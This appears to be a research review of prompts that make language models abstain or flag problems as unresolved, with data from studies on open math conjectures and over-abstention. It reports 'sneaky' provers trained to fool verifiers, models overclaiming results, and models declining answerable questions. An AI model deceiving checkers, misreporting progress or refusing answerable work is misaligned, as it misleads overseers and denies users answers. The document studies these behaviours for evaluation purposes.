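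Models may have a default confidence threshold for answering, which the prompt moves only a little. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, with no threshold in the prompt, was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77%. The researchers calculated this confidence from token probabilities instead of asking the model to state it. Confidence can therefore influence which questions a model declines even if a higher penalty doesn't make it decline more of them.

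The confidence a model reports in words may be a worse guide. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) had models choose an answer, rate their confidence, and then either give the answer to an imaginary user or abstain. Reported confidence was more closely related to whether the model gave the answer than to whether the answer was right. Asking for a confidence score may therefore partly reveal whether the model is already inclined to answer.

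One possible remedy is to split the task. According to Moon's summary of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), models made better choices when they answered, estimated their confidence and worked out the expected score in separate steps. Doing all three in response to a single prompt may be too hard for at least some models.

### Pairing stated confidence with a reward for abstaining

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested a prompt that asks the model to report its confidence as a number and states a payoff of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". The prompt also lists five principles, including "Do not make assumptions without evidence." An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected payoff of 2p − 1, so answering is better than saying "I don't know" only when p is above 70%.

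The main test used PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess so they could check whether it had withheld mostly wrong answers or just more answers overall, both right and wrong.

The study compared the full prompt with a plain question, with permission to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and with a filter that withheld the answers with the lowest stated confidence. The filter was set to give as many answers as the full prompt did. The table converts the published coverage and error rates into answers per 100 questions.

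| Method | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 45 right, 52 wrong | 56 right, 44 wrong | 31 right, 66 wrong |
| Permission to abstain | 23 right, 6 wrong | 48 right, 23 wrong | almost no answers |
| Confidence filter | 38 right, 18 wrong | 47 right, 23 wrong | 19 right, 26 wrong |
| Full prompt | 36 right, 20 wrong | 48 right, 23 wrong | 22 right, 23 wrong |

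Compared with the plain question, the full prompt removed about half to two thirds of the false final answers from all three models. Coverage fell from 97% to 56% for GPT-5 mini, from nearly 100% to 71% for Gemini, and from 96% to 45% for Llama. Most of the lost answers were wrong, so GPT-5 mini's precision rose from 47% to about 65%.

The evidence for the scoring rule itself is weaker. Simple permission to abstain worked about as well for Gemini, and the confidence filter worked slightly better for GPT-5 mini. Zong and colleagues measure the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld, and report an average improvement of 28.7% over the best method with matched coverage. That average combines a loss of about 8% for GPT-5 mini with gains of about 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama, so it depends heavily on Llama, the weakest model. The rule's advantage over simple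 permission is also clearest for Llama, which abstained on virtually every question when given only permission.

When the researchers removed one ingredient at a time from GPT-5 mini's prompt, each ingredient had a different effect:

| Prompt | Coverage | Wrong answers among those given |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 56% | 36% |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% |
| Without stated confidence | 25% | 26% |
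| Without principles | 68% | 42% |

Removing the payoffs made the model answer more questions and get more of them wrong, so announcing them helped. Removing the request for confidence made it abstain on three quarters of the questions, including many it would have answered correctly. The error rate among the remaining answers was lower, but the model became worse at choosing which answers to withhold. Asking for a confidence number seems to have kept the payoffs and principles from making the model too cautious overall. For Gemini and Llama, adding the principles helped more than adding the reward for abstention.

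Another test suggests that the model was not calculating expected scores. Zong and colleagues still asked the model for its confidence, but left out the principles and made one payoff at a time extreme. The thresholds below follow from the announced payoffs.

| Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer | Wrong answers among those given | Would-be errors withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
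| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 41.8% | 48.1% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 44.5% | 40.0% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% | 47.4% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never worth answering | 28.5% | 77.6% |

Increasing the penalty a hundredfold changed very little, though it should have stopped almost all answers. With 40 points for abstaining, even an answer certain to be right scores less than abstaining, yet GPT-5 mini still gave about two thirds of the answers that it would have got right. Zong and colleagues conclude that models respond far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. That fits Wang and colleagues' results but seems harder to reconcile with Moon's, since t is the reward for abstaining in an open rubric, and raising it barely changed anything. Moon suggests that a reward's existence may matter more than its size, though the 40-point reward had a clear effect on GPT-5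 mini.

The pattern holds across more than one dataset. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set, the full prompt was better than the simpler versions of the same scheme at withholding wrong answers rather than right ones. But every question had a short, known answer, so the study provides little direct evidence about flawed, underspecified or open problems. The principle about assumptions is the part of the prompt most likely to help with a problem like the undefined ⊗.

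### Warning that a strict checker will read the answer

A user might skip the numbers and just add a warning:

> A strict expert will check every step of your answer.

This specifies no penalty for a mistake and gives the model no explicit way to decline. The warning might make the model work more carefully or abstain more often, or it might only change how the answer sounds. None of the experiments above isolates the warning's effect, and no published test seems to do so. Naik and colleagues' strict prompt, for example, was given to the model that graded a proof, not the one that wrote it.

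The nearest evidence is indirect and mixed. Wang and colleagues found that even a penalty of 100 points hardly affected whether models answered, so there is little reason to expect much from a vaguer threat. But Zong and colleagues reduced false answers with a set of principles that included being responsible for one's words. No single principle accounted for the full effect, so the reduction can't be attributed to the one about responsibility. A fair test of the warning would keep the problem and the permission to abstain the same, and add only the sentence about the expert.

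A model told about a checker may also write to convince the checker. It might present a doubtful step more confidently or surround it with correct but irrelevant detail, which would make the mistake harder for a person to spot than in an ordinary reply.

Experiments with prover-verifier games show that a model can learn to do this. In these games, one model (the prover) writes a solution and another (the verifier) judges whether it is correct. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions to school-level mathematics problems. They also trained "helpful" provers to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and "sneaky" provers to write wrong solutions that would fool it.

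The researchers then asked people to check the solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful provers' solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. Writing for a verifier can therefore make a solution easier or harder to check, depending on what the training rewards.

The sneaky provers became deceptive because the researchers rewarded them for wrong solutions that passed. A prompt could create a similar conflict by explicitly telling a model to defend a wrong answer. An ordinary warning neither retrains the model nor tells it to deceive, so these games are not evidence that the warning makes answers more misleading.

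They don't rule it out either. A model may have picked up a tendency to please graders in training, and mentioning a grader could bring that out. Models can also write persuasive but unsupported claims without any warning, as when one called a false premise in quantum field theory "a fundamental result". To find out whether a warning makes this worse, researchers would have to measure how many wrong answers the model gives with and without it, and how often checkers accept those answers.

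## Does it work on open research problems?

Yang and Wang planted a contradiction in a beam problem, so they knew that the right reply was to reject the problem. An open problem has no known right reply to grade against. If a model claims a proof, someone has to check it, which in research mathematics usually takes a specialist. A reply of "unresolved" is also hard to grade, because the model might have been able to solve the problem. The earlier table listed no correct final answers for open problems, but that is accurate only for problems the model can't solve, and models can now solve some open problems.

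### Open problems that models can solve

The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) is a public database of number sequences, and its entries include many unproved conjectures. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026), of the research institute Epoch AI, gave models 492 of these conjectures, which another team had translated into Lean. A model could prove either the conjecture or its negation, and only proofs that passed an automatic check counted. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, with a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 reached 44%. (A second checker lowered the count for Opus 4.8 slightly, to 144.)

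In one of the cheaper results, a Claude model disproved a conjecture about numbers whose prime factors all end in the same digit, such as 39 = 3 × 13. It found the argument and wrote it in Lean for about $4. The conjecture was that 150 such numbers, all greater than 1, can be equally spaced with a gap of at most 2025. Take two primes that end in different digits and whose product is at most 150. If neither divides the gap, one of the 150 numbers must be a multiple of both, which is impossible because its prime factors would then end in different digits. At least one prime from every such pair must therefore divide the gap. This makes the gap a multiple of 2, 3, 5, 7 and either 11 or 13, so it is at least 2310.

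A reply of "unresolved" to that conjecture would have been honest, but also a false alarm. Whether "unresolved" is the best reply depends on the model and on how long it works. In Adamczewski's tests, the share of conjectures resolved rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, so the same reply could be reasonable after $5 of work but premature after $50.

The 30% figure is weak evidence about famous problems, because the team that assembled the conjectures had instructed Gemini to leave those out and to choose good candidates for automated proof. For nearly half of the conjectures, the OEIS entry lists no links or references, so few people may have tried to prove them. The test also doesn't measure false final answers, because a model that fails to produce a valid Lean proof gets the same score whether it reports failure or claims success.

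### A prompt that accepts "unresolved"

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt with an instruction to check, a status field and permission to decline. They built OpenConjecture, a collection of conjectures from recent mathematics preprints, and took one conjecture from each of 200 randomly chosen papers. The first model, GPT-5.6 Sol, received the full paper and had to begin its reply with a verdict of proof, counterexample or unresolved.

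The prompt told the model to recheck every step and to choose "unresolved" if any step relied on a claim it had neither proved nor cited. It described "unresolved" as acceptable and a claimed proof with a gap as far worse. If the model chose "unresolved", it had to give the strongest results it had established and state precisely what was missing.

Conjectures that remained unresolved went to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and then to GPT-6 Astra Pro. Each of these models also received the earlier attempts.

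| Model | Conjectures tried | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 33 | 49 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 11 | 15 | 92 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 11 | 6 | 75 |
| Total | 200 | 55 | 70 | 75 |

The models proposed resolutions to 125 of the 200 conjectures. A new instance of the same model then reviewed each one, and 84% passed. The researchers looked through these reviews for obvious problems, but no expert checked the mathematics, and they warn against treating the totals as a count of solved problems.

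Even with the cautious prompt, some of the claims were probably false. Roughly 12 to 16 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 82 proposed resolutions failed review. The true number of errors could be much higher, because the pass rate depends on how reliable the reviewer is as well as how good the proofs are. If the reviewer accepts 90% of correct resolutions and 20% of wrong ones, a pass rate of 84% means about 91% of the resolutions are correct. If it accepts 95% of correct ones and 70% of wrong ones, the same pass rate means only 56% are correct. The second case is plausible because models tend to accept their own mistakes.

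Later models proposed resolutions for 43 of the 118 conjectures that GPT-5.6 Sol left unresolved. These models were stronger and could use its work, so their results don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was too cautious. Seven of the 11 proofs from the third pass built on earlier attempts, which is a good reason to ask a model for partial results and the remaining gap instead of just "I don't know".

Those partial results also need checking. The unresolved replies typically contained five to eight statements with proofs and seemed close to a solution, but replies with more proved statements were no more likely to lead to a resolution in the next pass. In one case, GPT-6 Astra Pro reported that a central inequality from the previous attempt was false. A reply can correctly label a conjecture "unresolved" and still contain a false lemma.

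The prompts for the second and third passes instructed the model to seek a complete proof or counterexample and not to stop just because the problem was labelled open. They did not describe "unresolved" as an acceptable answer. Most replies still left the conjecture unresolved, so these models did not always need explicit permission to decline. However, the prompts included earlier attempts that had also ended unresolved, which may have served as examples, and the easier conjectures had already dropped out.

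### The same request, very different replies

In *OpenProblemBench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at whether models describe their own progress accurately. They gave seven models 82 open problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. Each reply was supposed to separate established results from conditional conclusions, heuristic arguments and remaining gaps. Four models then judged every reply, checking among other things for overclaiming, which means asserting more completeness, generality or verification than the argument supports. Overclaiming includes false final answers, but also calling a result general after checking only a few cases.

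The table shows how often each judge found an overclaim in replies from five of the models, excluding replies on which that judge reached no clear verdict.

| Model that wrote the reply | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | Kimi K3 as judge | GLM-5.3 as judge | Qwen3.8-Max as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 10% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9% | 4% | 7% | 5% |
| Kimi K3 | 46% | 40% | 73% | 66% |
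| GLM-5.3 | 32% | 16% | 72% | 71% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 30% | 73% | 93% | 77% |

The judges disagree too much for any single percentage to be reliable. For GLM-5.3, the estimates range from 16% to 72%, and the 32% from GPT-5.6 Sol rests on only 25 replies. But all four judges found that the two GPT models overclaimed much less often than the others. Kimi K3 found that GPT-6 Astra solved 13 of the 82 problems and overclaimed on none, so it counted the other 69 replies as accurate reports of incomplete work.

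All the models had been asked to mark their gaps, so the request alone was not enough to make a model report them reliably. The models also ran in different software, which may explain some of the difference.

### Predicting a solution and claiming one

A model can misjudge its chances on an open problem before it starts, or misjudge what it has achieved when it finishes. Only the second mistake produces a false final answer. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) measured how wrong a model was about its chances beforehand and collected some evidence on how wrong it was about its results.

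They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. The model had to choose conjectures that it estimated it could resolve with at least 50% probability, and it gave its estimate for each. Over the next three weeks, instances of the same model family worked on the problems with web search and computing tools.

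The researchers excluded 13 conjectures from the main analysis. Eight had already been solved when the model made its forecasts, and the other five had faulty or unclear statements. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87, or about 10%. Its average forecast had been 61.7%, which would have meant about 54 solutions.

| Forecast chance of success | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
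| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The forecasts were much too high in every row. The researchers also calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. The model scored 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time. The request may have contributed to the overconfidence, since a model that considered only 20 conjectures promising could not have listed 100 without inflating some of its estimates. Nearly half the forecasts were in the lowest permitted band.

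The forecasts may still help a mathematician decide which problem to try first. The model gave a solved problem a higher probability than an unsolved one about 71% of the time (an AUROC of 0.714, where 0.5 is chance). But there were only nine successes, and five came from two groups of closely related problems. When the researchers allowed for such groups in a slightly larger set of 92 conjectures, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, so the ranking could be no better than chance.

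The model's claims after its attempts were much more cautious than its forecasts. For 75 of the 87 conjectures, it made partial progress and did not claim a solution. Other people's work settled three of the others after the forecasts. In one example, the model gave itself an 85% chance of resolving a conjecture about a catenoid, a surface shaped like a soap film between two rings, in curved space. It reduced the conjecture to two inequalities but could not prove them, so the conjecture stayed open. Such a reduction can look like most of a proof until an attempt to write it out shows what is missing.

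This distinction also matters for scoring rules, because the p in a stated penalty is the chance that a finished answer is right, whereas Khaitan and colleagues asked for the chance of finding an answer at all. A model could greatly overestimate its chance of finding a proof and still judge a finished proof well. So Khaitan and colleagues' result adds little to Wang and colleagues' evidence that models are overconfident about answers they have already given.

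The 75 cases without a claim are encouraging, but we can't attribute them to prompting, because a separate instance of the model checked each claimed solution and could reject it. Khaitan and colleagues do not report the exact prompts or how many claims this reviewer rejected. If the reviewer rejected dozens, the solver would have given dozens of false final answers on its own.

### What mathematicians found when they checked

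*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test with expert grading. In this system, one instance of GPT-5.5 Pro, the author, writes and revises a proof, and another, the critic, reviews it. The instructions include a strict status field, which the author may set to "ready" only if it believes the solution is complete and rigorous, with no open gaps. Running out of time is not a sufficient reason. If the solution isn't ready, the author has to list each gap, what it has tried, and what would close the gap. The system returns a proof as a solution only if the author, the critic and a fresh critic with no memory of the earlier reviews all mark it as ready.

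The researchers collected 30 open problems from mathematicians, mostly at ETH Zurich, and sent the results back to them. Three runs failed for technical reasons, and six results had not yet received feedback. The mathematicians sorted the other 21 as follows:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Complete solution | 5 |
| Possibly complete, awaiting verification | 2 |
| Useful partial progress | 8 |
| No errors, but little progress | 4 |
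| Misread problem | 2 |

No reviewer reported that an output presented as a solution to the stated problem was mathematically false. This is the best evidence so far that a system can work on open problems without producing many false proofs, but the sample is small. Only about nine of the 21 outputs seem to have presented a complete solution, counting those in the first two rows and those for the two misread problems. Even if a quarter of such solutions were false, a sample of nine would contain no false ones about 8% of the time. The researchers also adjusted the prompts between runs in response to feedback.

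The two misread problems also count against the system. ProofCouncil correctly solved easier versions of them, but a user who takes such a solution as an answer to the original problem has received a false final answer, even if every step of the proof is right.

The second round of First Proof, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), was a harder test. It was a formal benchmark in which the organisers tested and graded four AI systems, whereas the first round was an informal experiment whose answers they did not grade. The ten problems are not strictly open, because their authors already had unpublished solutions, which allowed expert referees to judge the proofs more confidently.

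Schmitt and colleagues report that the referees judged ProofCouncil's proofs for six of the ten problems correct with at most minor revisions. It submitted nothing for one of the others because of technical errors. With a single query per problem, GPT-5.5 Pro solved four of the nine problems ProofCouncil answered, at about $12 per problem compared with $350 for ProofCouncil. On one problem, ProofCouncil's critic accepted a wrong proof that depended on a technical claim its references did not establish, much like the smuggled premises in the first round. On another, the critic rejected every version of a proof that the referees considered essentially correct.

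The researchers later gave GPT-5.5 Pro the wrong proof and asked it for a fresh assessment. The model identified part of the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It recognised how serious the gap was only after seeing the human solution, and an open problem has no known solution to show it.

In a third case, the critic that remembered earlier rounds accepted incomplete versions of one proof seven times, while fresh critics rejected all of them. A model that has followed an argument through several revisions may become too willing to accept it.

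*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that Google's Aletheia, an agent based on Gemini Deep Think, also generates, verifies and corrects its work in a loop. On the seventh problem in the first round of First Proof, one of Aletheia's proofs was valid and another was not. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) attributes the failure to a well-hidden error about multiplicity, the number of times something is counted. A second proof in the same document relied on the flawed one, so the error affected both.

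### No direct test of the status request

Jenne and colleagues changed the model, the supporting material, web search access and the wording between passes, so we cannot tell from their results what effect the "unresolved" option had. None of the other four studies (Adamczewski; Li and colleagues; Khaitan and colleagues; Schmitt and colleagues) compares prompts with and without a status request on the same open problems either.

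These studies show that recent models often leave a hard problem unresolved when the prompt allows it, but they can't show how many of those replies would have been false proofs without the request. The controlled evidence for status fields comes mainly from problems with planted flaws. It may not carry over to open problems, because a model can find a planted flaw such as a contradictory gauge reading with one calculation, while finding a gap in a research proof may require the insight the proof lacks.

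### Correct about the wording, wrong about the intent

A model can also answer the question exactly as written and still miss what its author meant. Two answers in Khaitan and colleagues' study did this. One conjecture involved a smooth, strictly convex function f of two variables and a number a. From these it defined the quantity

w = (det D²f)ᵃ,

where D²f is the table of second derivatives of f. It then required a certain weighted sum of the second derivatives of w to equal zero. The conjecture was that, under a further condition, f must be quadratic whenever a lies outside the interval from −2/3 to −1/3.

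The number 0 lies outside that interval. When a = 0, w equals 1 everywhere, so all its derivatives are zero and the equation places no restriction on f. The model could therefore use

f(x, y) = ½(x² + y²) + x⁴,

which meets the other conditions but is not quadratic. This refutes the statement as written but says nothing about the nonzero values of a that the conjecture's authors had in mind.

In the other case, the study's version of the conjecture omitted the word "integral", which would have required certain layers of a surface to have whole-number weights. The model built a counterexample with fractional weights. The researchers counted both answers as failures and removed the two conjectures from the main analysis.

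Lean did not help with either of these answers. Both missed the point, yet the researchers have complete Lean proofs of them with no extra assumptions. By contrast, the Lean proofs for several of the nine real solutions take some geometric facts as given, because Lean's mathematics library does not yet contain the necessary theory.

A similar problem can arise when someone translates a conjecture into Lean. One OEIS conjecture was that a sequence matches one printed in a figure in a paper. The Lean version defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the proof was immediate. Adamczewski expects at least some of the 492 translations to be faulty and notes that faulty ones are likely to be easier to resolve.

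To catch such errors, Khaitan and colleagues had one model translate each Lean statement back into English and another compare the result with the original conjecture. This exposed two mistakes in earlier drafts, including a missing condition. But the comparison works only if the original wording is right, and in the two cases above, the errors were in the written questions themselves.

The OpenConjecture results suggest that misplaced counterexamples are common. Models offered the trivial group, which has one element, as a counterexample to one conjecture and a single-point graph as a counterexample to another. The model that reviewed the counterexamples judged that a significant portion of those from the first two passes plausibly resulted from imprecise wording. This happened even though the prompts had told the models to interpret each conjecture in the spirit its authors intended.

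Some of the replies were quite open about the issue. They stated that the example refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated" and suggested changes that would exclude it. That is useful to a mathematician who reads the whole reply, but the status line still contained only the word "counterexample". The form had no label for a statement that needs correction, much as Yang and Wang's first form had no label for a flawed problem. A better form might separate the two claims:

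> State whether the statement as written is proved, refuted, or unresolved. Do the same for the statement the authors probably intended. If the two answers differ, explain which condition seems to be missing.

With this form, the model could have marked the first conjecture above as refuted as written and unresolved as intended. The form would not help if the model misunderstood the intended problem. ProofCouncil's prompts already told the author to state its interpretation of an ambiguous problem and not to silently solve a different one, but it still misread two of the 21 problems. Schmitt and colleagues point out that the critic shares the author's reading of the problem, so it is unlikely to notice the mistake.

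Unstated conventions can cause false alarms too. Specialists working on the seventh First Proof problem usually assume that the groups involved are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them, though not all such groups are. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* warns that a checker unaware of this convention may report the missing assumption as an error. The researchers added the linearity condition to the text by hand to test whether their checker could find the real mistake in Aletheia's invalid proof.

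## How many correct answers are lost to abstention?

Most prompts that reduce false final answers also make the model withhold some correct ones. For example, it may mark a conjecture "unresolved" when it could have resolved it. Whether such a prompt is worth using depends on how many false and correct answers it removes and how much those answers matter to the user.

### What a lost answer costs

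In this invented example, 80 of 100 problems are answerable and the other 20 are underspecified or flawed.

| | Correct answers | False answers to answerable problems | False answers to the rest | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 64 | 16 | 18 | 2 |
| Checking prompt | 58 | 10 | 6 | 26 |

The checking prompt removes 18 false answers and loses 6 correct ones. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a false one loses k points, the plain prompt scores 64 − 34k and the checking prompt scores 58 − 16k. The checking prompt scores higher when the penalty for a false answer is more than a third of the credit for a correct one.

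Of the 24 answers that the checking prompt withheld, a quarter were correct. As a group, they were at the threshold from the scoring prompts, where a penalty of one third for a wrong answer means that answering scores at least as well on average as abstaining only when the chance of being right is 25% or higher.

The break-even cost rises quickly as unanswerable problems become rarer. Suppose the model behaves the same way on each kind of problem and only the mix changes:

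| Share of problems that are answerable | Break-even cost of a false answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.11 |
| 80% | 0.33 |
| 95% | 0.70 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

When every problem is answerable, the checking prompt loses 7.5 correct answers per 100 and removes 7.5 false ones. A prompt can therefore look good on a test in which half of the problems are flawed and still be a poor choice for ordinary homework.

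### Better discrimination or more caution

A checking prompt may help a model tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, or it may just make the model decline more often. Signal detection theory separates these effects. Let H be the share of unanswerable problems that the model declines and F the share of answerable ones that it declines. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out, the two measures are

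d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model discriminates. The criterion, c, measures its general caution, and here a lower value means that it declines more readily.

Suppose a model declines 50% of unanswerable problems and 16% of answerable ones, which gives a d′ of 1. If a new prompt raises these rates to 84% and 50%, d′ is still 1, so the model has become more cautious but no better at telling unanswerable problems from answerable ones. If the prompt instead raises the rate to 84% for unanswerable problems and leaves it at 16% for answerable ones, d′ doubles to 2.

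Scoring matched pairs is a simpler test. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and decline the other, and it scores only if it gets both right. An agent that always acts or always declines scores zero. One that declines at random with probability q gets both right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%.

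In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, human participants recognised when to answer or abstain well above chance, but they were more accurate on the answerable questions than on those that called for abstention.

A researcher without matched pairs can compare precision at equal coverage. In the invented example, the checking prompt gives 74 answers, 58 of them correct. Withholding 24 of the plain prompt's 98 answers at random would leave about 48 correct ones, so the checking prompt clearly does better than random withholding. But that comparison is too easy, because a model that becomes more cautious tends to drop its most doubtful answers first, which raises precision even if the model is no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. A fairer comparison withholds the plain prompt's 24 least confident answers, much like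 the filter that slightly outperformed Zong and colleagues' full prompt for GPT-5 mini.

Calibration error, a common measure of how well confidence matches accuracy, cannot replace these tests. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that calibration error does not distinguish differences in sensitivity from differences in criterion.

Several studies suggest that prompts often change caution more than discrimination. In *Dr. No* (2026), an abstention prompt greatly improved models' results on unanswerable questions about images, but accuracy on the answerable ones collapsed. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports the same pattern for refusals of unsafe requests, where the model has to judge whether a request is dangerous rather than whether information is missing. In *Represented but misread* (2026), changes meant to alter a model's bias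 reliably shifted bias (c) in all 14 comparisons where neither condition was at a floor or ceiling, but shifted discrimination (d′) in only 3. That result is weaker evidence about checking prompts, which are supposed to change both what the model notices and how readily it declines.

### When preferences do not settle the answer

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested several prompts on preference questions, some of which cannot be answered from the ranking given. For example, someone who ranks pizza first, then sushi, burgers and salad should prefer pizza and burgers to sushi and salad, because pizza beats sushi and burgers beat salad. But the ranking does not show whether they would prefer pizza and salad to sushi and burgers. That depends on whether they care more about getting their favourite dish or avoiding their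 least favourite.

The researchers call a question determined if the ranking settles it and undetermined if it doesn't. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B at four levels of prompting:

- a bare question
- multiple choice with a "not enough information" option
- a caution, which either warned in general that preferences may not settle an answer or named the specific structure being tested
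- worked examples ending in "cannot be determined"

The table shows the published accuracies for two of the models as the number of correct replies out of 30. Each cell gives the count for determined questions first, then for undetermined ones.

| Prompt | GPT-5.2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 30, 0 | 30, 0 |
| Multiple choice | 29, 0 | 25, 11 |
| General caution | 13, 24 | 22, 19 |
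| Specific caution | 22, 8 | 8, 28 |
| Worked examples | 28, 3 | 29, 25 |

Every prompt that raised accuracy on undetermined questions lowered it on determined ones, and no prompt was safe for all four models. With the general caution, Gemini's score fell from 30 to 14 on determined questions and rose from 0 to 28 on undetermined ones. The specific caution helped Gemini and Claude but made GPT-OSS-120B fail most of the determined questions. Three of the four models kept choosing the bundle with the highest-ranked item instead of the "not enough information" option.

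Hosseini and colleagues conclude that prompting relocates the error instead of removing it, which fits some of the results better than others. If every lost determined answer was an abstention, GPT-5.2 with the specific caution declined 8 of 30 questions of each kind, so it did not distinguish between them. With the general caution, it declined 24 undetermined questions and 17 determined ones, for a d′ of about 0.7. It therefore distinguished between them to some extent, but it declined more than half of the determined questions. If only one question in ten were undetermined, this prompt would be worth using only if a false answer did more than six times as much harm as a correct one did good.

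GPT-OSS-120B shows both effects. Its d′ was about 1.0 with the general caution and 0.9 with the specific one, so switching between them mostly changed how often it declined. With worked examples, d′ rose to about 2.8, and the model got 25 more undetermined questions right and one fewer determined question right. These estimates are rough because each cell has only 30 questions, but a gain this large is hard to explain as trading one kind of error for another.

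But the examples had a narrow benefit. The researchers also asked about an item the person had never ranked, where the correct answer is again "unknown". Examples about unranked items raised accuracy from zero to between 83% and 97% for the three models other than GPT-5.2, while examples about bundles left those models at zero. If the examples had made the models more cautious in general, both kinds should have increased abstention. The models seem instead to have learned to recognise one kind of missing information, which helps only a user who already knows what kind to expect.

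How many correct answers are lost when a model can decline also depends on the model. In another test, the models received 150 comparisons among 100 items and had to say which of two items was preferred. The comparisons determined the answer for some pairs but not for others. Adding "not enough information" as an option raised Claude's accuracy on undetermined pairs from 0% to 100%, but cut its accuracy on determined pairs from 100% to 33%. Gemini's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% on undetermined pairs and stayed at 100% on determined pairs.

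The number of correct answers lost also depends on whether the model can solve the problem. Hosseini and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to reassign houses among ten owners so that no group could do better by trading among themselves, a condition that is sometimes impossible to meet. When told to return an empty answer if no solution existed, GPT-5.2 solved all 30 solvable cases, up from 23, and correctly rejected 24 of the 30 impossible ones, up from none. On a harder matching task with 30 people on each side, the same instruction raised correct rejections from 0 to 17 out of 30, but solutions to the solvable cases fell from 12 to 7. The researchers suspect that the model sometimes returned the empty answer when it had trouble finding a solution.

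The models lost fewer correct answers by declining when they only had to pick from ready-made solutions. No model chose "none of the above" when a valid solution was on the list. When the list had no valid solution, three models chose it in 56% to 61% of cases, and Claude chose it in 3%.

### Solvable questions with an "Unknown" option

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured over-abstention on questions that all have answers. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 1,000 logic questions that asked whether a conclusion is true or false given some statements. They then added "Unknown" as a third option without changing the questions.

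Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. The drop ranged from about 9 points for Gemini on one dataset to 39 points for GPT-5.4-nano on the other. On four sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions about science, medicine, general knowledge and logic, offering "Unknown" made little difference.

The drop in accuracy doesn't account for the wrong answers that abstention prevented. Assuming the models always gave a definite answer when they had no option to abstain, they averaged about 79 correct and 21 wrong answers per 100 questions. With the option, they averaged about 60 correct, 6 wrong and 34 abstentions. They gave about 19 fewer correct answers and 15 fewer wrong ones, and precision rose from 79% to 91%. The option is therefore worthwhile if a false answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a correct one does good,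 which is more likely in engineering than in homework help.

Ling and colleagues argue that the models could have answered the questions they declined. When they removed the option to abstain and asked those questions again, the models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But a model that knew only a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same. A separate classifier that read the models' reasoning found the correct conclusion in 41% of the abstentions and a wrong one in 37%, which also suggests that many of these answers were unreliable.

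The researchers also replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean", and the models chose it almost as often. They take this as a sign that models imitate the form of abstention instead of expressing real uncertainty. But one reply described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty, so a model may choose the word because it is the only available way to express uncertainty.

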